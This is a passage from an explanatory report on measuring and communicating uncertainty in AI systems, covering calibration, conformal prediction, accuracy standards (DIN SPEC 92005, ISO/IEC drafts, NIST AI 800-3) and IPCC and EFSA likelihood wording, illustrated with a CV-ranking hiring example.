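The provider can often correct such overconfidence without retraining the model, and Annex B of the DIN SPEC has a table of methods. One common method, temperature scaling, converts each confidence p into log-odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), divides them by a fixed number and converts the result back into a confidence. With a divisor of 1.3, the three confidences become about 0.91, 0.74 and 0.58, and the ECE falls to 0.021. The third bin gets slightly worse because the same divisor is used for all three. The provider should choose the divisor on one set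 of applications and report the error on another, since otherwise the error will look too low.

A low ECE can still hide serious faults. Suppose half the 200 applicants in the last bin are over 55, and the software is right about 40% of these older applicants and 80% of the others. The bin's accuracy is 60%, the same as its confidence, so its gap is zero. But the confidence is 20 points too high for the older applicants and 20 too low for the others. An assessor should therefore ask for the ECE of each group, although the results are less certain for small groups.

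The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. If the accuracy in the last bin were 0.70, the software would be underconfident there and overconfident elsewhere, and the ECE would be 0.075. An assessor who merged the last two bins would get 0.035 from the same predictions, because the opposite errors partly cancel. An ECE reported without its bins is therefore hard to compare with another.

Good calibration alone does not make a system useful. Software that attached a confidence of 78% to all 1,000 predictions would have an ECE of zero, since 780 of them are right, but it would not help recruiters find the 220 errors. Because the ECE is an average, it can also understate rare but extreme failures. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) points to measures such as the expected tail loss, which concentrate on the worst cases.

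### Where the uncertainty estimate comes from

The DIN SPEC distinguishes probabilistic models, which have uncertainty built in, from methods for measuring uncertainty that developers add to other models. Some of these methods work with any model, and others only with certain types.

Bayesian models have a built-in measure of uncertainty. They start with a range of plausible values for the model's parameters and narrow it as data arrive. For example, a model might estimate one parameter, the share of a university's graduates who get an interview, starting with every share equally plausible. After 8 interviews among 10 graduates, the estimate is 75% with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. After 800 among 1,000, it is 80% with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. The epistemic uncertainty has almost disappeared, but the outcome for the next graduate is still uncertain. A neural network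 has millions of parameters or more, so developers have to approximate this calculation.

Ensembles, like the five models above, are easier to build but multiply the computation needed to train and run the system. Kulaga notes that a small drone may not have the computing power for them. Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation to train. It runs a single network several times, randomly switching off parts of it, and uses the spread of the results as a measure of uncertainty. Sicking and colleagues explain that ensembles and dropout mostly capture epistemic uncertainty, whereas most methods that read uncertainty directly from a network's output capture aleatoric uncertainty. Developers therefore often combine the two types of method.

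A company that has bought a finished model usually can't use these methods because it can't retrain or modify the model. It can still vary the inputs and measure how much the output changes, for example by slightly rewording a CV ten times and comparing the scores. Researchers call this test-time augmentation. The company can also use an uncertainty wrapper, as in the DIN SPEC's traffic-sign example.

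A wrapper estimates uncertainty from the circumstances instead of from the model's own confidence. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) suggest that a wrapper for a traffic-sign camera could use rain and darkness as signs of poor input, and location to check whether the system is still where it is meant to operate. A decision tree divides the test cases by such factors into groups of similar situations, and the wrapper assigns each new case the uncertainty calculated for its group.

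*CUBICS* (2026), which uses a related method for safety-relevant systems, estimated the reliability of a person-detection component at 0.650 in clear daytime conditions and 0.250 in fog at dawn or dusk. The overall figure was close to the daytime one and hid the weakness in fog. For the CV-ranking software, the factors that distinguish situations could be scan quality, language and profession. Smaller groups describe a situation more precisely but leave fewer test cases for each estimate.

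### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction also works with a finished model. Instead of a confidence score, it produces a range or a set of answers that contains the right one in a chosen share of cases. In the split version, the provider keeps some cases separate from the training data and uses them for calibration:

1. The provider takes 99 applications that the software has not seen and that recruiters have scored out of 100.
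2. For each application, it calculates how far the software's score is from the recruiters' score. A larger distance means a worse prediction.
3. It sorts the 99 distances and chooses an error rate, here 10%. The threshold is the distance with rank (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90, so the 90th smallest. If the result is not a whole number, the provider rounds up.
4. If the 90th smallest distance is 8 points, the software adds and subtracts 8 points from every new score. An applicant with 71 points gets a range of 63 to 79.

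If the new applicant is a case of the same kind as the earlier 99, the new distance, still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the distances are put in order. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest, in which case the recruiters' score lies within the range. This holds however good or bad the model is, but a bad model gets a wide range.

The applicants in 20th and 21st place have 71 and 70 points, and their ranges overlap almost completely, so a recruiter who saw the ranges would know not to rely on their order.

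At a 10% error rate, the method needs at least nine calibration cases to produce a finite range, because with fewer the required rank is higher than the number of cases. The 90% coverage is an average over all the calibration sets the provider might have drawn. With 99 cases, the true coverage for one particular set is typically within about three percentage points of 90%.

The guarantee also holds only on average across applicants. If 900 of the next 1,000 applicants are under 55 and the range is right for 92% of them, it can be right for only 72% of the 100 older applicants and still be right for 90% overall. A provider can calibrate each group separately if it has enough scored applications from each.

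The result is less useful in yes-or-no tasks. If the set contains both "invite" and "don't invite", the recruiter learns only that the software couldn't rule out either answer. Jöckel and colleagues had such a task and chose an uncertainty wrapper, which gives a probability for a single answer.

### What happens when the applicant pool changes

The argument depends on the data being exchangeable, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case would be just as probable in any other order. Cases drawn independently from the same pool satisfy this assumption, but it may fail for applicants who arrive after a change in the job market.

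Suppose that 20% of the calibration applicants were career changers. Their CVs are unusual, so the range of 8 points either way contains the recruiters' score for 70% of them, compared with 95% of everyone else. The range then contains the score for 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 95% = 90% of all the calibration applicants, as promised.

The employer then advertises the job in a retraining programme, and 60% of the next applicants are career changers. Coverage falls to 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 95% = 80%. The range is now wrong for one applicant in five instead of one in ten, but recruiters still see the same 8 points and claim of 90%.

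If the mix of applicants is the only thing that has changed, the provider can give career changers more weight when it calculates the threshold. If recruiters have also changed their standards, the provider needs newly scored applications, which take time to collect. In the meantime, it can at least see from the logs that the mix has shifted, if they record the relevant features of each CV.

Attackers deliberately break the assumption that new cases resemble the calibration data. If an applicant hides white text in a CV, for example, the software may still report 98 points with the usual range of 8. Statistical guarantees of this type therefore do not replace the attack tests in prEN 18282.

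### What changes for language models

The scope of DIN SPEC 92005 includes natural language processing, but its table of contents has no heading for language models. The uncertainty of a language model's answer is harder to measure than that of a yes-or-no prediction, because many sentences can express the same answer.

Suppose a provider asks a language model how long an applicant has worked in sales. The model assigns a probability to each token in an answer, and multiplying these gives the probability of the complete answer.

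| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Six years" | 0.30 | Six years |
| "She has six years of sales experience" | 0.25 | Six years |
| "6 years in sales" | 0.20 | Six years |
| "Four years" | 0.25 | Four years |

The most probable wording has a probability of only 30%, which suggests high uncertainty. But the wordings that mean "six years" have a combined probability of 75%. Entropy, which measures how widely probability is spread, is 1.99 bits for the wordings and 0.81 bits for the meanings. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call the second figure semantic entropy in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. In practice, a developer generates several answers to the same question and has another model sort them by meaning, and that model can also make mistakes.

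Consistent answers may also be wrong. If the model misreads a date in the CV the same way each time, the semantic entropy is close to zero. Longer texts also contain many claims. If each of ten statements in a CV summary has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that the whole summary is right is about 60%. One confidence figure for the summary would not help a recruiter find the error.

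A simpler approach is to ask the model for its confidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, asks models to give a confidence from 0% to 100% with each answer. The first models tested, including GPT-4o and o1, answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly and had calibration errors above 70 percentage points. The benchmark squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, so these errors are not directly comparable with an ECE.

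The result exaggerates how overconfident the models were in ordinary use. The organisers tested the questions on leading models and rejected those the models could answer, which left mainly questions that a confident model gets wrong. The models are also old by the standards of December 2026. But the test does show that a model's stated confidence can be almost worthless on unusually hard questions, where users need it most.

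OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to see whether they decline to answer when unsure.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |

A ranking by accuracy alone would put o4-mini first, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. A company choosing a language model to read CVs should therefore ask for the share of wrong answers as well as the share of right ones. Neither test shows how well calibrated a model's confidence is on CVs, so the company would still have to measure this on its own documents. According to Kulaga, research on uncertainty in language models is in an early phase.

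### The international successor and DIN SPEC 92006

ISO and IEC are turning DIN SPEC 92005 into an international technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25223. According to the proposal that BSI published for comment, existing AI standards do not consider uncertainty quantification in detail. The new specification would have the same sequence of clauses as the German document, from terminology to requirements, but would cover AI systems in general and all stages of their life cycle.

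The project began in August 2024. In May 2026, the Serbian standards catalogue still listed it at the stage where ISO registers new projects. IABG leads the work, and its *AI Assurance* gives early 2028 as the expected end date. That is after the AI Act's December 2027 deadline for hiring software, so providers will have to use the DIN SPEC or their own methods until the work is finished.

The international version should have more authority, because a technical specification must follow the ISO/IEC rules on national participation and approval. DIN lists a joint working group on functional safety as responsible for it. The proposed scope omits the German version's exclusion of safety functions, so this group could consider how much uncertainty is safe, though the proposal includes no commitment to set limits.

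CEN-CENELEC does not seem to have a successor project to the DIN SPEC. The closest is prEN 18229-4, which StandICT.eu describes as covering the accuracy of AI systems. IEEE does not appear to have taken up the DIN SPEC either. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers' VVUQ 70 subcommittee is working on standards for assessing the credibility of machine learning in mechanistic and process modelling, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Data-Driven Machine Learning Models in Nuclear Engineering Applications* (2025). These standards would be more useful to engineers who model reactors than to employers.

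DIN SPEC 92006, published in February 2026, sets requirements for the tools that test AI systems. DIN lists DIN SPEC 92005 among the documents that the newer specification refers to. Kaharova, Komenda and colleagues wrote DIN SPEC 92006 in response to a need identified in Germany's 2022 roadmap for AI standards (*Künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026).

The document's table of contents lists correctness, reproducibility and protection against falsification among the requirements. The document also introduces a card that describes each tool, with entries for the testing technique, the data and the output. If the maker of a calibration tool recorded its bins on such a card, an assessor could tell whether an ECE of 0.035 rather than 0.075 was due to a better model or only to wider bins.

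## Accuracy standards and how sure a test result is

DIN SPEC 92005 deals with the uncertainty of a single prediction, but buyers often see only one figure for the whole system, such as "90% accurate". Article 15 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. It does not expressly require them to state how much chance or a poor choice of test cases could have changed the figure.

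### What 900 right answers out of 1,000 prove

Suppose a new version of the CV-ranking software gets 900 of 1,000 invitation predictions right in a test. With another 1,000 applications from the same pool, the provider might have counted 885 or 912. The usual 95% confidence interval allows for this luck of the draw:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here p is the share of right answers and n is the number of test cases. With p = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the interval is 90% plus or minus 1.9 points, or about 88.1% to 91.9%. For a subgroup of 50 applicants over 55, with 45 of the 50 answers right, the interval is about 81.7% to 98.3%.

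The provider needs four times as many test cases to halve the width of an interval. It would need to test about 865 older applicants to know the system's accuracy for that group to within two percentage points.

The formula is an approximation that becomes less accurate for small groups and for results close to 100%. If the software got all 50 older applicants right, the formula would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies certainty. The Wilson interval, a better method for small groups, gives 92.9% to 100% in that case and 78.6% to 95.7% for 45 out of 50. A declared range therefore needs to come with the method used to calculate it.

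A narrow interval doesn't help if accuracy is the wrong metric. If recruiters invited only 100 of the 1,000 applicants, software that rejected everyone would also be right 900 times. ISO/IEC's *Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022) warns that accuracy can be overstated in this way when one outcome is much more common than the other. Balanced accuracy, which averages the software's accuracy on invited applicants (0%) and rejected applicants (100%), would be 50%.

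### Errors the interval leaves out

The formula accounts only for random variation in the choice of test cases. At least three other problems can shift the result further.

The test data may not resemble the applicants the employer gets. If the software is less accurate for career changers, its overall accuracy falls when more of them apply, just as the coverage of the prediction ranges fell in the earlier example. A drop of that size, from 90% to 80%, would put the accuracy far outside the interval.

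Some of the labels, meaning the answers that count as right, may be wrong. Suppose the software's measured accuracy is 90%, but the provider recorded the recruiter's decision incorrectly for 50 of the 1,000 applications. If the software's mistakes are unrelated to those errors, its true accuracy is about 94.4%, because the test counts some of its right answers as wrong. If it learned the same errors in training and repeats all 50, its true accuracy is 85%.

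The test cases may also not be independent. If the 1,000 applications came from 100 people who each applied ten times, and the software is always right or always wrong about a person, the provider has effectively tested 100 cases. The interval should then be plus or minus 5.9 points.

### How a laboratory would report the result

Laboratories that measure weight or temperature have had a common approach to such problems since 1993, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM). The laboratory first corrects for known errors. It then lists everything else that could have moved the result in an uncertainty budget, and expresses each item as a standard deviation. Some of these come from repeated readings and others from outside knowledge, such as a calibration certificate. If the items are independent of each other and simply add up, the laboratory combines them like this:

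u = √(u₁² + u₂² + …)

For example, if repeated weighings contribute 3 milligrams of uncertainty and the calibration weight contributes 4, the combined uncertainty is 5 milligrams. Laboratories often double this figure to get a range with roughly 95% coverage, which in this case is plus or minus 10 milligrams.

A provider could draw up the same kind of budget for its 90%. The first number below comes from the formula above, and the rest are invented.

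| Source of doubt | How the provider could estimate it | Standard uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Which 1,000 applications it happened to draw | The confidence interval formula | 0.95 points |
| Wrong labels | A second panel re-judges 200 applications | 1.0 points |
| Random differences between runs | Repeat the whole test | 0.5 points |
| Applicants who differ from those in the test | Compare results across past customers | 1.5 points |
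| Combined | | 2.1 points |

Doubling this gives 90% plus or minus 4.2 points, or 85.8% to 94.2%, which is more than twice as wide as the original interval. Testing ten times as many applications would only reduce the margin from 4.2 to 3.8 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from sources other than sample size. A provider that looked only at the confidence interval would probably spend money on more test cases when it should be checking labels.

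### Why AI tests lack an agreed reference

Measurement science also requires traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations from the result to an agreed reference. For example, a laboratory's calibration weight has a certificate from another laboratory with a more accurate weight, and so on up to the definition of the kilogram.

No such chain exists for "an applicant worth inviting", because the labels come from recruiters, who disagree. ISO/IEC suggests measuring their agreement with a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two recruiters each invite 20% of applicants and agree on 85% of them, they would agree on 68% by chance alone, so kappa is (0.85 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.53. Disagreement is a much smaller problem for tasks with a checkable answer, such as reading number plates.

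Public test sets also lose value with use, because their questions end up in training data. In July 2026, NIST announced a programme called AITE that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute datasets and NIST supplies common metrics and scoring. The common scoring makes results more comparable, but the hidden labels still come from whoever contributed the data.

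Article 15 requires the European Commission to work with metrology bodies and others to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. In its report on a pilot evaluation called ARIA, NIST lists "capturing and propagating measurement uncertainty" among the areas it is still developing.

### Which standards ask for a range

Five standards or drafts are the obvious places for a general requirement to report such ranges, but none appears to contain one so far.

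| Document | Subject | Stage | What is public on confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | Project since August 2026; no draft listed | Nothing |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | Project since August 2026; no draft listed | Nothing |
| prEN 18281 | Accuracy of computer vision | Enquiry held in spring 2026 | No heading for them |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance measurement | Specification published in 2022; full standard in draft | Significance tests in the 2022 edition |
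| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical tests of robustness | Vote on the draft closed in April 2026 | Mentioned in an example |

StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements* shows that the European Commission's request lists accuracy and robustness as separate items. This may be why JTC 21 split its joint draft into two parts. The public scope of Part 4 covers requirements and guidance on accuracy for every sector but gives no details. DIN dates both the accuracy and robustness projects from 4 August.

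The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, took about 19 months from the start of the project to public enquiry. At that pace, the two new parts would reach enquiry in March 2028, three months after the AI Act's requirements start to apply to hiring software. They will probably be faster, since the working group can reuse the joint draft. According to ISS, a comment period on that draft ended on 6 January 2026. Even so, both parts are likely to miss the end of February 2027, when the Commission's request expires.

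prEN 18281 is much further along. CEN's *Evaluation methods for accurate computer vision systems* (2026) defines about forty metrics for tasks such as detecting objects or tracking them through a video. It describes them as "point-in-time measurements under defined test conditions" that do not guarantee stable performance elsewhere. Users must correct for imbalance between classes, for instance with balanced accuracy, and the computation of every metric must be fully reproducible. Two assessors with the same outputs and labels should therefore get the same figure, but they would not learn how much it might change with other images.

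The draft only recommends that test data be statistically representative of real conditions. Its clause on resources, which covers the size and diversity of test data, is at most a page long. The draft still refers readers to prEN 18229-2 for robustness, although that number now belongs to the part on transparency. The forecast publication date is 3 March 2027, three days after the Commission's request expires.

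ISO/IEC 4213 matters more for hiring software. The 2022 specification covers classification, such as sorting applicants into "invite" and "don't invite". It prohibits any overlap between test and training data, as well as using the test set to tune the model. It also has a clause on significance tests, which assess whether a difference between two models could be due to chance.

The introduction's example compares a new model with 97.8% accuracy to the best existing one, with 96.2%. Suppose both figures come from the same 500 cases, so the new model got 489 right and the old one 481. The McNemar test, which the specification includes, uses only the cases where exactly one model was right. If the new model was right on nine of these and the old one on one, two equally good models would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. If the split was 19 to 11, they would do so about 20%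 of the time. Both splits give the same accuracy figures, so a buyer can't tell from them whether the new model is better.

The successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will turn the specification into a full standard and extend it to the other tasks in its title. Recommendation is probably the closest of these to ranking applicants. The draft dates from mid-2026, and the result of the vote does not appear to be public. A related draft, ISO/IEC 23282, covers systems that process language and was open for comment in Finland until 4 November (ISO/IEC, 2026).

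### What ISO/IEC 24029-3 counts as robust

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1 (2021) is an overview. Part 2 (2023) describes formal methods, which can prove mathematically that a network behaves as specified for every input within a defined range. Such proofs are hard to obtain for large networks, so Part 3 describes statistical tests, which cover more situations but give weaker guarantees.

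The simplest test in the draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), measures how much a system's performance drops between expected and unexpected conditions. The organisation running the test must set a threshold for the drop beforehand and justify it in the documentation. If the drop is below the threshold, the system "shall be considered robust" in that respect.

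Suppose the CV-ranking provider sets a threshold of 3 percentage points for the drop in accuracy on badly scanned CVs. The software gets 900 of 1,000 ordinary CVs right and 875 of 1,000 badly scanned ones, a drop of 2.5 points, so it passes. But the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from −0.3 to 5.3 points, so the true drop could easily be 4 or 5. With 100 CVs in each group, the result would be even less informative, and the software could still pass. The draft mentions confidence intervals only as one way to describe how results vary when a developer retrains the model on resampled data.

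Setting the threshold in advance is still a safeguard because it stops the provider from choosing a limit that fits the result. The draft weakens this safeguard somewhat by letting an organisation that set no threshold at the start choose one during development, after a first look at the system's performance.

### NIST's two kinds of accuracy

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, released in February 2026, introduces AI 800-3, a report that covers the statistics in more depth than any of these drafts. The report distinguishes two things that an accuracy figure can measure. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in a test, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. An employer who wants to know how well a model would do on next year's applicants needs generalized accuracy.

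The main example uses results from 22 large language models on three common tests. On one test, BIG-Bench Hard, a group of the models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks. "Penguins in a Table" asks questions about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies" asks whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent on repeats of the same question in the table task than in the logic task, but their results varied more from one table question to the next.

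An exaggerated version shows why this matters. Suppose each task has 100 questions.

| | Always right on 83 questions, always wrong on 17 | 83% chance of being right on every question |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy after ten runs | 83% exactly | 83% ± 2.3 points |
| Generalized accuracy after one run | 83% ± 7.4 points | 83% ± 7.4 points |
| Generalized accuracy after ten runs | 83% ± 7.4 points | 83% ± 2.3 points |
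| What would make the result more certain | New questions | More runs |

An evaluator who confuses benchmark accuracy with generalized accuracy can report an uncertainty range that is far too narrow or too wide. NIST found that the ranges on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, were wider for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy. Some pairs of models may therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

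NIST also demonstrates generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of a right answer equal the model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the method estimates both from all the results together. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave similar accuracy figures with narrower uncertainty ranges. It also showed that the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

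The narrower ranges depend on extra assumptions, which evaluators can only partly check. A better statistical model also doesn't make an unrepresentative test representative. If a hiring test contains only office jobs, "similar questions" means more questions about office jobs, and the range may be narrow but wrong for warehouse jobs.

### The case against fixed thresholds

If test results can be reported with their uncertainty, a standard could in principle set a minimum accuracy and require providers to prove they meet it. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, argue that a standard for AI in general cannot do this. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. AI is also usually one component of a larger system, so the harm from an error depends on what people do with the output.

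AI is hard to test for several reasons. The same model can give different outputs for the same input. Its behaviour depends on data that the provider may not control, and small changes in that data can cause large drops in performance. Because models are updated frequently, a single test at launch is not enough.

Under one proposal, general standards would define the test methods, and sector profiles would set the limits. For example, a profile for clinical decision support could require a system to detect a minimum share of sick patients, clear a minimum share of healthy ones, and give confidence estimates that stay calibrated across specified groups.

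They also redefine reproducibility. Two laboratories need not get identical outputs, but the measured properties should remain stable under controlled variation. Their protocol could run like this for the CV-ranking software:

1. The provider fixes the random seeds (the starting values for the software's random choices) and the software versions, and measures a baseline, say 900 out of 1,000.
2. It makes controlled changes that reflect real use, such as different seeds, reworded CVs and another server, and measures how far the result moves.
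3. It reports a confidence interval for each safety-relevant metric and declares which parts of the system behave randomly.
4. It supplies the test environment so that outside laboratories can repeat the test.
5. The laboratories report the variation they find between runs and between types of hardware.

### How far the proposal gets with hiring software

The argument about sectors is convincing, and it fits Pouget and colleagues' doubts about precise limits for AI. A committee that tried to find a single number for all sectors would probably settle on one too low to protect anyone.

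The argument from randomness is weaker. Laboratories have always measured things that vary, and the GUM was written for such measurements. If five runs of the CV-ranking software gave 898, 903, 900, 896 and 903 right answers, the standard deviation would be 0.3 percentage points, a third of the uncertainty from drawing 1,000 applications. Randomness may be a serious obstacle for agents that take many steps, where a different early choice can change everything that follows. For software that sorts applicants, the bigger obstacles are disagreements about the labels and about what error is tolerable.

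The protocol also does not address mistakes in the provider's own test. If every laboratory uses the provider's test environment and labels, they will all reproduce those mistakes. Five laboratories could confirm an accuracy of 90% when the true figure is 85%. To detect the error, at least one of them would need to collect and label its own applications.

The second layer is mostly missing. Portail Qualité's list of JTC 21's major projects in July 2026 included no profile for hiring. Until somebody writes one, each provider will set its own limits, as under EN 18286 and the cybersecurity draft. Bisconti and Galisai want results to stay within declared bounds, but a provider can easily achieve this by declaring wide bounds.

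General standards need not wait, because much of what makes an accuracy figure trustworthy does not depend on the sector, as this possible division of labour shows.

| Subject | What a general standard could require | What a hiring profile would have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | A confidence interval and the method behind it | How wide is too wide |
| Groups | A result and the number of cases for each relevant group | Which groups, and the largest acceptable gap |
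| Labels | A second opinion on a random sample | Whether past hiring decisions are a suitable reference |
| Stability | Results for repeated runs and altered inputs | The largest acceptable variation |
| Pass or fail | The lower end of the interval must reach the minimum | The minimum |

The last row matters considerably. If a profile set the minimum at 88%, a product with a true accuracy of 87% would pass about one in five tests with 1,000 applications if only its measured accuracy had to reach the minimum. It would pass fewer than one in 100 if the lower end of the interval had to reach 88%. The stricter rule would be harder on small companies, because a good product tested on few applications would often fail. A score of 90% would just pass on 1,000 applications (900 right) but fail on 50 (45 right).

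## The IPCC's likelihood scale and telling people how sure an AI is

A provider can calculate a probability correctly and still mislead readers. If the CV-ranking software calls an applicant "likely" to get an interview, one recruiter may take that to mean a 60% chance and another 90%. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has had fixed meanings for such words since at least 2005. Psychologists have also tested whether readers understand those meanings, so the IPCC's scale is a useful precedent for AI.

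### The IPCC's two scales

*Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the current rules. It uses one scale for likelihood, the probability of an event or result, and another for confidence, a judgement of how good the evidence is and how far it agrees. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and is not a probability.

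A coin toss shows the difference between likelihood and confidence. Heads is "about as likely as not", and anyone can say so with very high confidence. IPCC authors are not allowed to use the same phrase for a question that nobody has studied, because it would present a lack of knowledge as a 50% chance. They should normally use the likelihood terms only when they have high or very high confidence. If they have enough information, they should preferably give a numerical range instead of a word.

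AI systems need a similar distinction, because "50%" can mean that the case is borderline or, as with applicant B in the earlier example, that the models disagree. A separate note such as "few similar CVs in the training data" would show the recruiter which it means.

Even experts find it difficult to keep the scales apart. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* notes criticism that IPCC authors applied the rules inconsistently in their fifth report and that the distinctions between the scales remain unclear. Recruiters untrained in the scales would probably find this even harder.

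### How readers interpret the words

The table gives the likelihood scale. The two right-hand columns show how participants interpreted four of the terms in an experiment reported in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009).

| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading without numbers in the text | Median reading with numbers |
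|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 67% | 70% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 33% | 17% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Not tested | Not tested |

The 223 participants, mostly students, read 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability its authors had in mind. Without numbers, the median estimate was the same for "unlikely" and "very unlikely". A quarter of the participants put "very likely" below 70%.

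Some participants could open the official table of meanings at any time, but this helped only a little. For "very likely", 6% of them gave lower and upper limits that both fell within the IPCC's range, compared with 3% of people without the table. Printing the range next to each word worked better, cutting the share of estimates outside the official ranges from 53% to 41%. A provider that defines its terms only in the instructions for use should therefore expect many recruiters to misread them on the screen.

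In 2014, David Budescu led a larger study of more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. Verma, Howgego and Padma reported on the news site SciDev.Net that 27% of participants understood the words as the IPCC intended, compared with 40% of those who also saw the numbers. According to Fordham University, where Budescu worked, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Budescu suspected that people's own beliefs about the climate influenced their answers, which would explain why so many misunderstood the words even when they saw the numbers.

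One IPCC author, N. H. Ravindranath, saw no reason to change the system, because policymakers from 195 countries had raised no serious objection. This is weak evidence, since people who misread a word seldom know it.

The choice of words matters even when readers agree on the probability. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, ran eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one of them, participants put "unlikely" at 24% on average and "there is a small possibility" at 19%. Yet 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" was disagreeing with colleagues, compared with 22% for "a small possibility". Almost everyone associated "unlikely" with reasons why the event would not happen. In another experiment, a range of 10–33% directed attention to the chance that the event would happen, much as "a small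 probability" did.

The same may apply to hiring. A recruiter who reads that an applicant is "unlikely to be invited" may look for reasons to reject them, while one who reads that the applicant has "a 20% chance of an invitation" might look more closely at the CV.

### The food safety authority's rules

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food and animal feed, has more detailed rules than the IPCC for presenting uncertainty. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) sets out these rules for eight kinds of statement, from an unqualified conclusion to a full probability distribution. It also distinguishes three audiences by how much science they are likely to know.

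EFSA tells its communicators to:

- state exactly what a probability refers to;
- always give the numerical range, and put it before any word, as in "66–90% certain (likely)", because readers then understand it more consistently;
- use each word only for its assigned range;
- say plainly when the experts could not reach a conclusion, and avoid language that hints at one;
- keep graphs of full probability distributions away from general audiences, who often misread them.

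In one of its examples, experts estimated that 16 out of every 100 dairy cows slaughtered in Europe in 2015 were pregnant. They were 50% certain that the true average was between 9 and 27, and 98% certain that it was between 2 and 60. These ranges show readers how uncertain the experts were.

EFSA's "likely" stops at 90%, while the IPCC's extends to 100%, so an AI provider that promises to use "standard probability terms" would have to say whose standard it means.

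Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is limited. They relied on judgement where research was missing, and they call for more studies of whether different formats lead people to make different decisions.

### What happens when an AI system states its confidence

Language models usually answer in fluent prose that gives little sign of doubt. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge such answers. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. They did not see the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to possible answers.

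Participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. In random pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75–78% of the time, compared with 59–60% for participants' confidence and 50% for guessing. Longer explanations made participants more confident without improving their judgement.

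The researchers then had the models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". When they counted only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became more accurate and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But the participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer even when they had reason to doubt the model's. A recruiter is in a stronger position because they can read the CV. The models are also old now, although fluent text is probably still hard to judge.

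*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) compared several formats in an experiment with 5,151 American AI users. Each participant saw one chatbot answer, about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw a label for high or low confidence, a percentage (85% or 30%), a more prominent speech bubble, source icons, or source icons with wording that expressed confidence or doubt.

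The effects were small. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 on average and answers marked as low confidence at 3.62. Their ratings of right and wrong answers differed by about the same amount. Participants trusted labels slightly more than percentages, even though most of the eight people the team interviewed separately had preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the format no longer affected their trust.

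The researchers attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the indicators contained no information about accuracy. The experiment therefore shows how people react to a confidence display, but not how much a well-calibrated one would help them.

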